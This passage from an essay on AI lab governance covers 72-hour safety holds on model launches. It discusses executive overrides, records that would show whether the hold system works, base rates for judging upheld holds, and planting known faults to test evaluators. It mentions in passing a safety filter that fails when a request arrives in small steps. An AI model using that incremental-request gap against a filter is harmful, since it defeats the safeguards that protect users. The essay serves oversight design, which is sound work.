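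Overrides could also become a habit. Most launches that go ahead against an objection will turn out fine, just as most pilots who continue a bad approach land safely, and each one will make the next feel more normal. The second signatory may start to sign without reading. The board's committee should therefore judge an override by what the signatories knew at the time, not by whether anything went wrong. If leadership overrides more than, say, a third of holds in a year, outside assessors should examine all of them.

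It isn't necessarily a good sign either if the chief executive never overrides a hold. Explaining an override in writing may have become so embarrassing that the chief executive lets every 72-hour hold run its full length, even when releasing the model sooner would do more good.

### Records that would reveal trouble

To tell whether the scheme works, a lab needs a few simple records rather than one dramatic case. Someone outside both the safety and launch teams, such as internal audit, should keep those records.

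| Record | What might indicate trouble |
| --- | --- |
| Number of holds per launch | None for a year, or a sudden rise before one team's launches |
| Share upheld, meaning that the lab changed the model or delayed it further | Nearly all, which suggests that people wait until they are certain, or nearly none |
| Time from finding to hold, from hold to decision, and from decision to effect | Decisions that come only as the limit runs out, or stops that take hours to work |
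| Share overridden, and who signed | One person signs nearly every time, or the reasons read alike |
| Problems found after launch that someone had noticed before | Any case in which the person had the power to hold and didn't use it |
| Careers of people who imposed holds | Slower promotion, worse reviews or more departures than among their colleagues |

The share of holds upheld is easy to misread. In the earlier example of ten reviewers, a single reviewer's flag was right only about 39 per cent of the time, so a lab with evaluators that good should expect most holds to turn out to be unnecessary. An executive who saw that six holds in ten had delayed a safe model might conclude that the evaluators were too cautious, even though they were doing their job well.

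Small numbers make this worse. If a lab has six holds in a year and each has a 39 per cent chance of being justified, there is about a 5 per cent chance that none of them is. Labs should pool several years of records and include updates and internal deployments, which are much more frequent than major launches. They could also share anonymous counts with each other. METR's example adds regular anonymous surveys of how comfortable staff feel about raising concerns, which would help to distinguish a year without problems from one in which staff were afraid to report them.

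None of these records includes the dangers that everyone missed. To estimate how many there are, a lab could occasionally plant a known fault in a model before a practice launch, such as a filter that fails when a request comes in small steps, and see whether anyone finds it and imposes a hold. Evaluators would practice stopping a launch when no customer was waiting, and the lab would learn whether it can reach its toxicologist by phone.
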